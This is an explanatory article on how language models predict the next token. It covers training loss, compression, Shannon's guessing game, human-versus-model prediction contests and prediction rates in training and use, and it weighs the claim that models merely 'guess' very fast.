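# Next-token prediction, and the claim that language models only make very many guesses per second

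## The claim that language models guess very fast

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly working out what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train a model on an enormous body of existing text to predict the next word or piece of a word at every point. The finished model then writes its answers one piece at a time. A popular summary is that the model is only guessing, and that it looks clever because it guesses millions of times a second. Some people use this summary to dismiss the models, while others use much the same description to explain why they work so well.

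### Tokens, parameters and the generating loop

Language models read and write in *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word. In English, most tokens are close to whole words, often with a space attached. Words in other languages break into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. A model's *vocabulary* is the full list of tokens it can use. Andrej Karpathy, in *microgpt*, his February 2026 guide to a working language model in 200 lines of code, puts the vocabulary of a commercial model at about 100,000 tokens.

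The model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities depend on the model's *parameters*, numbers that start out random and change during training. Karpathy's toy model, which learns from 32,000 first names and then invents new ones, has 4,192 parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens.

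*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. A program takes a stretch of existing text, has the model compute probabilities for the next token, and looks up which token actually follows. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that token's probability. A model that has only been pretrained is called a *base model*.

To write text, a program runs the same function in a loop. The programmer tingerwu (2026), in *模型明明答對了，我們為什麼還不相信它會推理？* (roughly, "The model clearly got it right, so why don't we believe it can reason?"), ran a small base model on the unfinished sentence "The answer to 2 + 3 is". This text is nine tokens long, including two bare spaces. The most probable tenth token was another space, at 63 percent. The program added the space and ran the model again on the longer text. This time the most probable token was "5", at 56 percent, followed by "4", at less than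 10 percent. The next tokens were a period (38 percent) and "What" (13 percent). By the end of the run, the model had written "5. What is the answer to 2 +".

The base model answered the question and then began another one. This is normal for a base model, because its training rewards plausible continuations and exercises often appear in series. Later training makes a model answer and stop.

Models that work this way are called *autoregressive* because they produce a sequence one element at a time, each depending on all the earlier ones. In tingerwu's run, the program always added the most probable token, which is unusual. Chatbots generally draw the next token at random according to the probabilities, since always taking the most probable one tends to make text formulaic, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes in an explainer.

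### From Markov's letters to GPT

Predicting text is older than the computer. In *N-gram Language Models*, another chapter of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) trace the mathematics to Andrei Markov. In 1913 Markov sorted 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into vowels and consonants, and computed how likely a vowel was given the one or two letters before it. Claude Shannon applied the same method to English words in 1948, and a few years later turned prediction into a guessing game for people. The resulting *n-gram models* estimate how likely "blue" is after "so beautifully" by counting how often "so beautifully blue" occurs in a large collection of text and dividing by the count for "so beautifully". From 1956 Noam Chomsky argued that such models could never fully account for what people know about grammar, and many linguists ignored statistical work for decades. Engineers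 revived it in the 1970s, when Fred Jelinek's group at IBM and James Baker at Carnegie Mellon used n-grams to recognize speech. The IBM group first used the term "language model" for the technology.

Counting has two weaknesses. The number of parameters grows exponentially with the length of the word sequences, and counts for one word don't improve predictions for similar words, so a count for "steep hill" doesn't help predict "steep slope". Neural networks avoid both problems. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural language model that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar ways. OpenAI later pursued prediction on a much larger scale. In a 2017 project that CSET describes, its researchers trained a model only to predict product reviews, one character at a time, and found that part of it had become extremely good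 at telling favorable reviews from unfavorable ones. OpenAI released the first GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer") in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. In late 2022 it released ChatGPT, which gave the general public access to a further-trained successor to GPT-3.

### The argument in four premises

The "guesses per second" wording has no traceable author. It belongs to a popular argument that circulates in talks, columns and explainers, usually in fragments. Set out in full, the argument runs:

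1. A model learns by guessing the next token and receiving a correction.
2. This happens millions of times a second.
3. The finished model writes by the same act, repeated.
4. Guessing, however fast, is not reasoning.

The conclusion is that language models do not reason.

The description of training comes from reputable sources. CSET sums up pretraining as "guessing, checking, and updating" and illustrates it with "Mary had a little lamb". Given "Mary", the model assigns probabilities to possible next words. The program compares these with the actual next word, "had", adjusts the parameters, and moves on to "Mary had". Karpathy supports the premise about writing. He explains that ChatGPT runs the same core loop as his toy model (predict, sample, repeat), at a far larger scale and with further training to make it conversational.

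The claim about speed is less well sourced. The closest match is aichemist-vaults' *AI as a Predictive Guesser*, an anonymous set of notes on an April 2026 summit, which describes AI as a guesser "operating at millions of cycles per second". The notes cite no source for the figure, and it is unclear whether a cycle is a prediction, a written token or a tick of a processor's clock. They also draw a rather mild lesson, that users should stop feeling intimidated and give the guesser more context.

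Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* on June 6, 2025, that language models produce text "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word is likely to follow another. The blogger jsr6720 quoted the line in *ai and the man behind the curtain* and found it oversimplified but close to the central point.

Harper asserts that guessing excludes thinking. Gleb Lisikh, a researcher and IT manager, argues for this in a column for the *Western Standard*. He says a conclusion deserves trust only if someone deduced it or checked it against the world. He argues that language models can do neither, because their architecture does not implement logical inference and they have no access to reality, which leaves only "statistical guessing dressed up in conversation". His crucial claim, about deduction, concerns what happens inside the network, so the form of the output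 cannot settle it. A function that returns probabilities might look them up or work them out through several steps of inference, and the output could be identical.

Other critics dispute the argument's account of training. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), a reply to Harper, Kelsey Piper objects that pretraining is only the first stage. Piper gave GPT-2, a base model, the words "who was the president in 1880", and it continued with text about an invented politician instead of an answer. Today's chatbots do answer, because developers train them further to follow instructions and prefer accurate replies. Piper therefore considers "stochastic parrot", a nickname used by critics of language models, obsolete. One reader replied beneath the article that all of this later training only shifts the probabilities, so the models remain next-token predictors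 at every stage.

Piper and the reader both have a point. *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) distinguishes how a model produces text from what it learns. The model produces one token after another throughout. In pretraining, a token becomes more likely because it appeared in existing text, but in much of the later training it becomes more likely because the model itself produced it in an answer that scored well. McGoldrick therefore accepts the label "next-token predictor" for a base model but considers it incomplete for the models people use. Piper and the reader mostly agree about the mechanism but disagree about which part of it the name should describe.

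### The same description as an explanation of intelligence

The opposite camp accepts the same account of how models are trained and how they write, but concludes that enough guesses, made fast enough, add up to intelligence. Lisikh lists a version of this among the myths about AI and compares it to hoping that a car will fly once its tires are big enough and spin fast enough. Some texts combine both positions. The page description of AI/TLDR's *How Do LLMs Actually Work?* (2026), a beginner's guide, reads "LLMs don't think — they predict the next token, billions of times", and the guide then attributes everything a chatbot has ever told anyone to that one trick.

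The more careful versions of the claim are about learning. Jurafsky and Martin write in their August 2026 draft that models acquire knowledge of language, concepts and the world "simply by being taught to predict the next word, again and again". In their examples, a model has to learn some arithmetic to complete "The square root of 4 is" reliably, and has to learn that roses, dahlias and peonies are all flowers to complete "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by".

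Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 essay by Scott Alexander, extends the point to people. Alexander relies on predictive coding, a neuroscientific theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. The best way to predict what one will see and hear near a tiger is to know things about tigers, so a brain that learns this way ends up with a model of the world. People don't conclude from this that human thought is only guessing the next sensation. Alexander thinks the dismissive argument about AI makes this mistake by confusing the process that shaped a system with what the system does once shaped. The comparison depends on predictive coding being roughly right about brains, and Alexander calls it close but not exact. The distinction between a training process and its product does not depend on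 the theory.

Speed has very little effect on what a model learns. If Meta had trained Llama at half the pace, with the same text and the same corrections, it would have ended up with the same parameters at a later date. The explanations given by Jurafsky, Martin and Alexander depend on a great many varied corrections and a network that can retain what it learns from them. Gwern also separates speed from intelligence in *llms can be faster*, a 2025 comment, writing that even AI systems that never became much smarter than people could still become much faster. A fast model does more work in an hour, which matters a good deal in practice, but we cannot tell from its rate per second whether the work involves reasoning.

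The claim that guessing is not reasoning has also become harder to defend. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how Claude and Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis in November 2026, and how the community of the proof-checking language Lean verified the proof. Claude writes one token at a time, like other language models. Someone who accepts all four premises must now maintain that Claude's share of the proof took no reasoning, or that all the reasoning came from Alpöge.

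### Three things that "guess" can mean

Part of the trouble is that "guess" is ambiguous. In tingerwu's run, it could refer to the list of probabilities with "5" at the top, to the "5" that the program added to the text, or to the whole reply. Whether "guess" is a fair description depends on which of these is meant.

The list is a *prediction*, made before any word is chosen. CSET uses "guess" in this sense when it writes that the model makes a guess at how likely different words are. USC's *What Could the Model Have Said?* (2026), a classroom exercise on a small model's ten most probable next words, opens with the heading "The Model Doesn't Pick a Word — It Produces a Distribution". A prediction resembles a weather forecast. If a forecaster's 56 percent chance of rain came out of a long calculation, few people would call it a guess, even if the forecaster was bad at the job.

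A *sampled token* is the token that the program draws from the prediction and adds to the text. This draw involves luck. If tingerwu's program had drawn at random, it would have written something other than "5" at that step about 44 times in 100. "Guess" describes this step better than any other, although the draw is weighted by the predicted probabilities, and all the interesting work goes into producing those.

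An *attempt* is a complete answer, which may run to thousands of sampled tokens. Lisikh's phrase about guessing dressed up as conversation refers to attempts. Some attempts are fairly called guesses, such as a bare number with no reasoning to support it. The word "guess" fits a page of worked algebra much less well, and it fits even less well an answer that passed a check that rejected the wrong ones.

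The four premises use "guess" in more than one of these senses. In pretraining, a model makes predictions but samples no tokens, because the next token is already in the text. When it writes, it also samples tokens. "Guessing is not reasoning" sounds obvious mainly because readers picture a bad attempt, such as a person blurting out an answer without working it out. The argument is harder to accept if "guess" keeps one meaning throughout. If it means an attempt or a sampled token, the premise about pretraining is false, because a model in pretraining produces no answers and samples no tokens. If it means a prediction, that premise is true, but the last premise then means that no calculation ending in a list of probabilities can contain reasoning, which very few people would find obvious.

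## How a single prediction is scored and learned from

In pretraining, a program corrects the model's predictions by comparing them with existing text. We can work through one correction by hand if the vocabulary is small enough.

### One training step

Suppose a toy model can output only four tokens: "cup", "pot", "sink" and "sea". The training text is "She poured the water into the pot", and the program gives the model everything before "pot". The model's calculations end with a score, or *logit*, for each token. In this example, the scores are 1.39 for "cup", 1.10 for "pot", 0.69 for "sink" and 0 for "sea".

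The *softmax* function converts scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total. Here the four powers come to 4, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, so the probabilities are 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent.

Next, the program looks up the actual token, "pot". The loss for this prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that "pot" received, which is −log 0.30, or 1.20. A probability of 100 percent would have given a loss of 0, and 1 percent would have given 4.61. The average loss over many predictions is the *cross-entropy loss*, and pretraining consists of reducing it.

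To do that, the program needs the *gradient*, which measures how fast the loss would change if each score rose a little. In terms of the scores, the loss equals the logarithm of the sum of the four powers, minus the score of "pot". The slope of the first part with respect to any token's score works out to that token's probability, and the second part contributes −1 for "pot" alone. So the gradient is the predicted probability minus 1 for the actual token, and the predicted probability minus 0 for every other token. The program then moves each score against its gradient. In this table it subtracts half the gradient:

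| Token | Score before | Probability before | Gradient | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 1.39 | 40% | +0.4 | 1.19 | 32% |
| pot (actual) | 1.10 | 30% | −0.7 | 1.45 | 41% |
| sink | 0.69 | 20% | +0.2 | 0.59 | 18% |
| sea | 0.00 | 10% | +0.1 | −0.05 | 9% |

The loss on "pot" falls from 1.20 to 0.88. If the model had already given "pot" a probability of 99 percent, the gradient for "pot" would have been only −0.01 and almost nothing would have changed. Each prediction in training also provides much more feedback than a person gets from guessing "cup" and hearing "wrong". The person learns one fact, while the model gets a separate correction for every token in its vocabulary, about 100,000 in a commercial model.

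A real program can't edit the scores directly, because the network computes them from its parameters. It works backward through the network with the chain rule of calculus (*backpropagation*) to find a gradient for every parameter. It then subtracts from each parameter its gradient times a small number, the *learning rate*. *Training & teacher forcing*, an unsigned online tutorial, explains that training is slow if the rate is too low and overshoots if it is too high. It adds that one update usually averages the loss over a batch of hundreds of passages, often millions of tokens. One occurrence of "pot" therefore changes a real model far less than it changes the toy one, because its correction is averaged with all the others in the batch.

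### A whole passage in one run

The toy model gave "cup" the highest probability, but the next word in the text was "pot". The program then gives the model "She poured the water into the pot" for the next prediction, whatever the model predicted. Engineers call this *teacher forcing*. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an engineering college in Indiana, describe it as giving the model the correct history. The slides also call the training *self-supervised*, because the text itself provides the correct answers and nobody has to label anything. When a model writes, it has to continue from its own tokens instead. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that teacher forcing does harm on some tasks.

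Teacher forcing makes training much faster. The whole passage exists before training starts, so the network can process it all at once and produce a prediction at every position in a single *forward pass*, meaning one run from input to output. The input then also contains the answers, so a *causal mask* stops the network from using them. Each position collects information from other positions as a weighted average, and the mask sets the weight of every later position to zero. The prediction after "She poured" can use those two words and the prediction after "She poured the" can use those three, but neither can use "pot".

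Training passages are long in practice. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on passages of 4,096 tokens. The loss adds up the penalties over the whole passage, so most of the predictions it scores can draw on hundreds or thousands of earlier tokens.

### Why the logarithm rewards a true forecast

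A model trained under a different scoring rule would learn something different. Suppose "She poured the water into the" appears 100 times in the training text, followed by "cup" 70 times and by "pot" 30 times. One model gives "cup" 70 percent and "pot" 30 percent, and another gives them 99 percent and 1 percent. If the score were the number of times the most probable token was right, both models would score 70 out of 100, and training would not favor either. If the score were the probability given to the actual token, the first model would average 0.58 and the second about 0.70, so training would favor the model that exaggerates the probability of "cup".

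Under the logarithmic rule, where lower is better, the results look like this:

| Prediction for "cup" / "pot" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% / 30% | 0.61 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.76 |
| 99% / 1% | 1.39 |

A prediction scores best on average when it matches the actual frequencies. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if no other prediction has a better expected score than the true probabilities. The gradient shows why the logarithm has this property. If the model gives "cup" probability p, the gradient on the word's raw score is p − 1 in the 70 cases where "cup" follows and p in the 30 cases where it doesn't, which averages to p − 0.7. The corrections therefore push the probability up on average when it is below 70 percent, push it down when it is above, and cancel only at 70 percent.

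*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that the expected loss is the sum of the data's *entropy* and the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is and doesn't depend on the model. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the data's and is zero only when they match. In the example, the entropy is 0.61, so even a perfect forecaster would have that expected loss. The 99 percent model's overconfidence adds another 0.78.

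Pretraining therefore teaches a model to forecast, which means assigning probabilities to the possible next tokens. If a model always gave all its probability to the most likely token, its loss would become infinite the first time a different token came next. This is a problem for the popular argument, in which training is a long series of guesses marked right or wrong.

The best-scoring prediction matches the frequencies in the text, though, and text contains errors. If a popular wrong answer appears in 30 of the 100 documents that answer a question, the best-scoring prediction gives it a probability of 30 percent. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues make the more general point that ordinary pretraining isn't explicitly linked to whether an answer is correct.

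### Perplexity and compression

Researchers report the loss in several units. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. Dividing the loss in nats by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) gives *bits per token*. Raising e to the power of the average loss in nats gives *perplexity*. A model with a perplexity of 6 is as uncertain, on average, as someone predicting the roll of a fair six-sided die.

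Karpathy's toy name generator has a vocabulary of 27 tokens, the 26 letters and a marker for the boundary between names. Karpathy reports a loss of about 3.3 before training, when the model gives every token about the same probability. That is the natural logarithm of 27, so the perplexity is about 27. After 1,000 training steps the loss is about 2.37, for a perplexity of roughly 11. The model still can't tell which letter comes next in an unfamiliar name, but its uncertainty is now equivalent to a choice among about 11 equally likely tokens instead of 27.

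Perplexity doesn't measure how often a model's top guess is right. If one token has a true probability of 90 percent and another has 10 percent, always picking the likelier one will be right nine times in ten, yet the perplexity is 1.38. Per-token figures also depend on how a model splits text into tokens, so fair comparisons between models use bits per character.

Bits also measure the length of a message. Suppose we want to send eight tokens: four are "cup", two are "pot", one is "sink" and one is "sea". Without any prediction, we need two bits per token to tell the four possibilities apart, so the message takes 16 bits. If a predictor gives "cup", "pot", "sink" and "sea" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, we can use the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 respectively, and the message takes 14 bits. With the probabilities in reverse order, it would take 21. A predictor that used the surrounding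 text to give each actual token a probability of 1/2 would need only 8.

In each case, a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, which is the training loss in different units. Real probabilities are rarely neat fractions like these, but *arithmetic coding* can handle them. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the slice that belongs to the actual token, divides that slice in the same way for the next token, and so on to the end of the text. Any number inside the final slice identifies the whole text. A token with probability 0.3 followed by one with 0.5 leaves a slice 0.15 wide, which takes about 2.7 bits to specify. The receiver recovers the text by running the same model and repeating the divisions. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the length of the code as approximately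 the sum of −log₂ p over all tokens, so how well the text compresses depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts it.

*LLMZip* (2023) tested this with LLaMA, an early model from Meta, on two million tokens of text8, a standard sample of Wikipedia. LLaMA's loss implied 0.7093 bits per character, and the compressed file used 0.7101. ZPAQ, a conventional compression program, used about 1.4. Access to more of the earlier text helped a lot. On a sample of one million tokens, the result was 0.91 bits per character when the model could use only the previous 31 tokens and 0.73 when it could use 255.

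These comparisons somewhat overstate how well the language model compresses text, because they leave out the size of the model, which the receiver also needs. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) argues that this size becomes negligible once the same model compresses enough text. LLaMA had also been trained on Wikipedia, which could have helped it, and *LLMZip* tested it on a recently published book for comparison. Neither point affects the equivalence between prediction and lossless compression. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) describes the two as essentially the same problem, and found that language models could also compress data other than text.

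This partly explains what it means to say that a model has to learn something in order to predict. A predictor can use any regularity in the text, whether in spelling or in the plot of a novel, to save bits. The loss doesn't show which regularities a model has found, or whether it memorized them or worked them out.

### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon measured how predictable English is, decades before a machine could predict it well. His idea was that anyone who speaks a language knows an enormous amount about its statistics without being able to write it down, and that a guessing game could draw that knowledge out.

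In the simplest version, the player guessed a passage one character at a time, choosing from the 26 letters and the space. After each wrong guess, the player learned the right character and moved on. In a passage of 129 characters that began "The room was not very light", the player got 89 right, or 69 percent. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

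Shannon then copied out the passage with a dash in place of every correct guess. He pointed out that this version contains as much information as the original, although most of the text appears to be missing. The player's identical twin, if "mathematically, not just biologically identical", would make the same guesses and could therefore fill in every dash. This is the compression scheme described in the last few paragraphs, with a person in place of the model.

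In another version, the player kept guessing until the character was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. Out of 102 characters, the player needed one guess for 79 and more than five for only eight. To measure how much the earlier text helped, Shannon took 100 samples from Dumas Malone's *Jefferson the Virginian*. The player could consult a dictionary and tables of letter frequencies. The first guess was right 51 times in 100 with four letters known and 80 times in 100 with 100 letters known.

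The guess numbers give upper and lower limits on the entropy of English. The twin could turn them back into the text, so they carry the same information, and their own entropy sets the upper limit. For the lower limit, Shannon worked out the most predictable kind of text that could have produced the same counts, in which the next letter is sometimes certain, sometimes one of two equally likely letters, sometimes one of three, and so on. With 100 letters known, the limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with 4.75 bits if all 27 characters were equally likely. Shannon settled on about one bit, which means that roughly three quarters of ordinary English is redundant.

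Shannon's limits rest on thin evidence, one hundred samples from one book. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney recalculated them from Shannon's counts and found that smoothing out the random variation in the counts moves the upper limit from 1.24 bits to 1.43. Counting guesses also loses information, because a player who is sure of a letter and a player who slightly prefers it make the same first guess. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, therefore had players bet. At each step the player divided all their capital among the 27 characters, lost the stakes on the wrong ones, and got back 27 times the stake on the correct one. These bets assign a probability to every character, which Shannon's guesses did not. A player who spread the money evenly would always break even. In the long run, capital grows fastest for a player who divides it according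 to the true probabilities, and its logarithm rises and falls with the same sum of log p that measures a language model's loss.

Language models can be scored on the same game without bets, because they output a probability for every possible next token. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran Meta's Llama-3.3-70B over 925 stories from Reddit and measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token, a perplexity of about 13. At three to four characters per token, this is about one bit per character, as Shannon estimated.

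Scheibner and colleagues tested four fairly small models on much longer contexts than any human player could manage. With 100 characters of earlier text, the values were within Shannon's limits. They kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, partly because the models could predict a growing share of tokens almost with certainty. Poems were harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia articles, and their values seemed to level off. When Scheibner and colleagues trained a model of their own, it learned short-range patterns quickly and long-range ones only gradually. The last few hundredths of a bit may thus depend on something mentioned pages earlier, and a small fall in loss can reflect a new ability to use it.

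### People against models

People supplied the original estimate of how predictable English is, so an obvious test is to have them compete with the models directly. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) ran two such contests in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*.

Shlegeris and colleagues had 60 people read random web pages one token at a time and try to name the next token. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29 percent right. GPT-3, from 2020, got 56 percent on the same material, and even GPT-Neo-125M, a model with about a thousandth as many parameters, beat every player. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took around five hours, but they ended up between 26 and 32 percent, so practice didn't obviously help. When the researchers kept only the tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models became considerably smaller. They couldn't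 tell how much of this was because players had struggled with the awkward way models divide text, and how much was because the filter also removed many rare names, which models may know better than people do.

Language models are trained to assign probabilities to possible next tokens, which a contest to name one token doesn't test. The other contest was designed to measure human perplexity. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so 54 people compared two at a time, the true next token and a decoy from GPT-2. They chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1 to 99 percent, that a given token was the true one. Points followed a logarithmic rule, because a rule that counted only right and wrong answers would have encouraged players to overstate their confidence. A player who thought GPT-2's text looked just like human writing would have had to answer 50 percent every time to be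 honest, which would have made the answers useless. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore weighted the points so that the best strategy was to answer as if the decoy had been a random token.

People did worse than GPT-2 here as well, but this result is less reliable. Some players found the scoring hard to follow, and people who are bad at putting numbers on their confidence score poorly even if they have a good sense of the language. The method also assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind. The original online write-up, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, acknowledges that the human result is worse than the perplexity of 7 to 60 per token implied by Shannon's figures.

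Readers of that write-up raised the more basic objection that the brain may well predict language all the time without our being able to report its predictions. If so, a few hours of an unfamiliar computer game would be a poor measure of how well it predicts, just as GPT-3 would fail if someone connected it to a robot and told it to play by clicking a mouse. One reader contrasted the game with Go, where AI beat people who had trained for years. These are fair objections to the claim that models predict better than brains do, but not to the narrower finding that people lose to quite small models when asked to play this game.

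Reading times avoid this problem because readers don't have to report anything. People read predictable words faster, and for years, models that predicted text more accurately also matched people's reading times better. Oh and Linzen (2026) show in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that this trend reversed from about 2022. As models improve further, they predict words much better than readers seem to. This evidence is indirect, since reading speed depends on more than prediction, but it supports the same conclusion as the games.

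Oh and Linzen attribute the models' lead largely to memory. "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" is easy to complete for anyone who knows he was born in Tupelo, and models have had far more opportunity to learn such facts. A typical English-speaking child hears or reads at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion. Models' memory of the text in front of them also doesn't fade. When a passage is repeated, they predict the second copy almost perfectly, while people do much worse. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* also warns that stored knowledge may explain the models' advantage, and adds that a good next-token predictor could still be bad at planning.

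Language models can also be tested on how well they predict what people would say. In a *cloze* test, people fill in the next word of an unfinished sentence. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common answers were "hive", "swarm" and "bee". *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared people's answers to 3,085 such sentences, each with at least 100 answers, with predictions from Pythia, a family of small research models. Larger models matched people better, but even the best match was not close. The model assigned a probability of only about 25 percent to words that three quarters of people chose.

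Jacobs and Grobol suspect poor calibration, but part of the difference may come from the task. People completing a sentence look for a word that finishes it, while running text can easily continue with an adjective, such as "new", which was among the top five for one of the smaller models. A model can therefore be right about the text it trained on even when it fails to predict the answers people give in a test.

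Guesses from even a hundred people also hold less information than one good prediction. With 100 answers per sentence, a word that comes up once in a thousand and a word that comes up once in a million will usually both score zero. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) gives this as one reason why model probabilities explain reading effort better than cloze answers do.

A model that predicts text well doesn't necessarily write well. GPT-2 beat the players in Shlegeris's experiments at prediction, but people write far more coherently than GPT-2 does. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible way to continue, while a predictor has to assign probability to all the plausible ones, including trivial variations in wording. A small model can gain much of its score from those variations and still write an incoherent story.

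## How many predictions are made per second

In the popular argument, a model guesses and is corrected millions of times a second. Most AI companies don't publish the figures needed to check this, but some developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do.

### The rate in training

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that pretraining took 2.664 million GPU hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. GPUs are the chips that do most of the computing in AI. Dividing by the number of chips gives about 1,300 hours (54 days), or 4.68 million seconds. Each token in the training text is the answer to one prediction, so the model made about 3.2 million predictions a second. DeepSeek-V3 also predicted one token further ahead at each position, and counting those extra predictions would double the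 rate.

Trinity Large, a 2026 model from Arcee AI, made predictions faster during training. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) says the model was trained on 17 trillion tokens, using 2,048 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. The company's blog post, *Trinity Large*, adds that pretraining took 33 days.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Trinity Large |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 17 trillion |
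| Pretraining time | 54 days | 33 days |
| Predictions per second | 3.2 million | 6.0 million |
| Predictions per update, at the full batch size | 63 million | 134 million |
| Time between updates | 20 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Updates in the whole run | about 240,000 | about 140,000 |

"Millions of times a second" is accurate for predictions but far too high for corrections. For most of the training run, DeepSeek's program updated its parameters about once every 20 seconds, after working through 15,360 passages of up to 4,096 tokens each. It made up to 63 million predictions between updates, all with the same parameters, so nothing in one passage could improve the predictions in the next.

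Developers sometimes accept fewer corrections to a model in order to train it faster. After 4.9 trillion tokens of training, Sirovatka and colleagues raised Trinity Large's batch size from 101 million tokens to 134 million because the chips could then process the text faster.

The rate explains how a model can learn from so much text. At one prediction per second, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would have taken about 470,000 years. Oh and Linzen say a typical child encounters at most 100 million words by age 12. The cluster would have processed that many in about 40 seconds, or two updates.

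The number of predictions doesn't explain why they are good, though. DeepSeek trained two experimental models, one with 15.7 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and one with 228.7 billion parameters on 540 billion tokens. The smaller model made about two and a half times as many predictions in training, but it still predicted worse on a standard collection of test texts, at 0.729 bits per byte against 0.658 (lower is better, and a byte is about one character of English). The larger model had more room to store what it learned and did almost nine times as much arithmetic for each prediction.

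### The arithmetic behind one prediction

A forward pass consists mostly of multiplying numbers by parameters and adding up the results. Each parameter in use takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a prediction takes roughly two operations for each one.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. It is a *mixture of experts*, which means that most of its layers contain 256 blocks of parameters, and the network selects eight of them for each token, along with one block that it always uses. At two operations per parameter, one prediction takes about 74 billion operations. A person doing one sum a second would need more than 2,300 years to do that many. The true number of operations is somewhat higher, because the network also compares each token with the earlier text, which takes more work as the text gets longer. Training roughly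 triples the number of operations, because the program also runs backward through the network to find the gradients.

Trinity Large uses 13 billion parameters per token, so it needs only about 26 billion operations for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters, so it needs about 810 billion operations. This difference is one reason Trinity Large trained faster.

More arithmetic doesn't guarantee a better prediction either. In DeepSeek's own comparison, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.548 bits per byte and Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.542, almost the same, though Llama did eleven times as much arithmetic per prediction. The two models had trained on similar amounts of text, so the network design, the choice of training text and the training method must explain why DeepSeek-V3 did almost as well with less arithmetic.

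### The rate in use

A model generates text far more slowly than it processes text in training, because each new token depends on the one before it. The program has to finish one token before starting the next, so it can't work on every position at once.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services, measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second on the model's most thorough setting. That is faster than a person reading 240 words a minute, or four words a second. But at 54 tokens a second, the model would need more than 16 hours to write as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3 predicted in one second of training.

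OpenAI offers a faster "Ultrafast" tier that runs GPT-6 Astra at up to 300 tokens a second for six times the standard price, according to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's annual developer event. The chipmaker Cerebras advertises up to 750 tokens a second for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol (Er, 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*). The highest independently measured speed cited here is 3,431 tokens a second, about a thousandth of the training rate. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports this figure for a much smaller model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, on new Nvidia hardware. The test served one request at a time, and hardware shared among many customers would be slower for each of them.

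Providers reach much larger totals by serving many people at once. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that in DeepSeek's service, a single H800 chip generates an average of 1,850 tokens per second across all its conversations. The same type of chip processes prompts at up to 9,213 tokens per second, or 4,026 excluding text that the system had already processed and stored.

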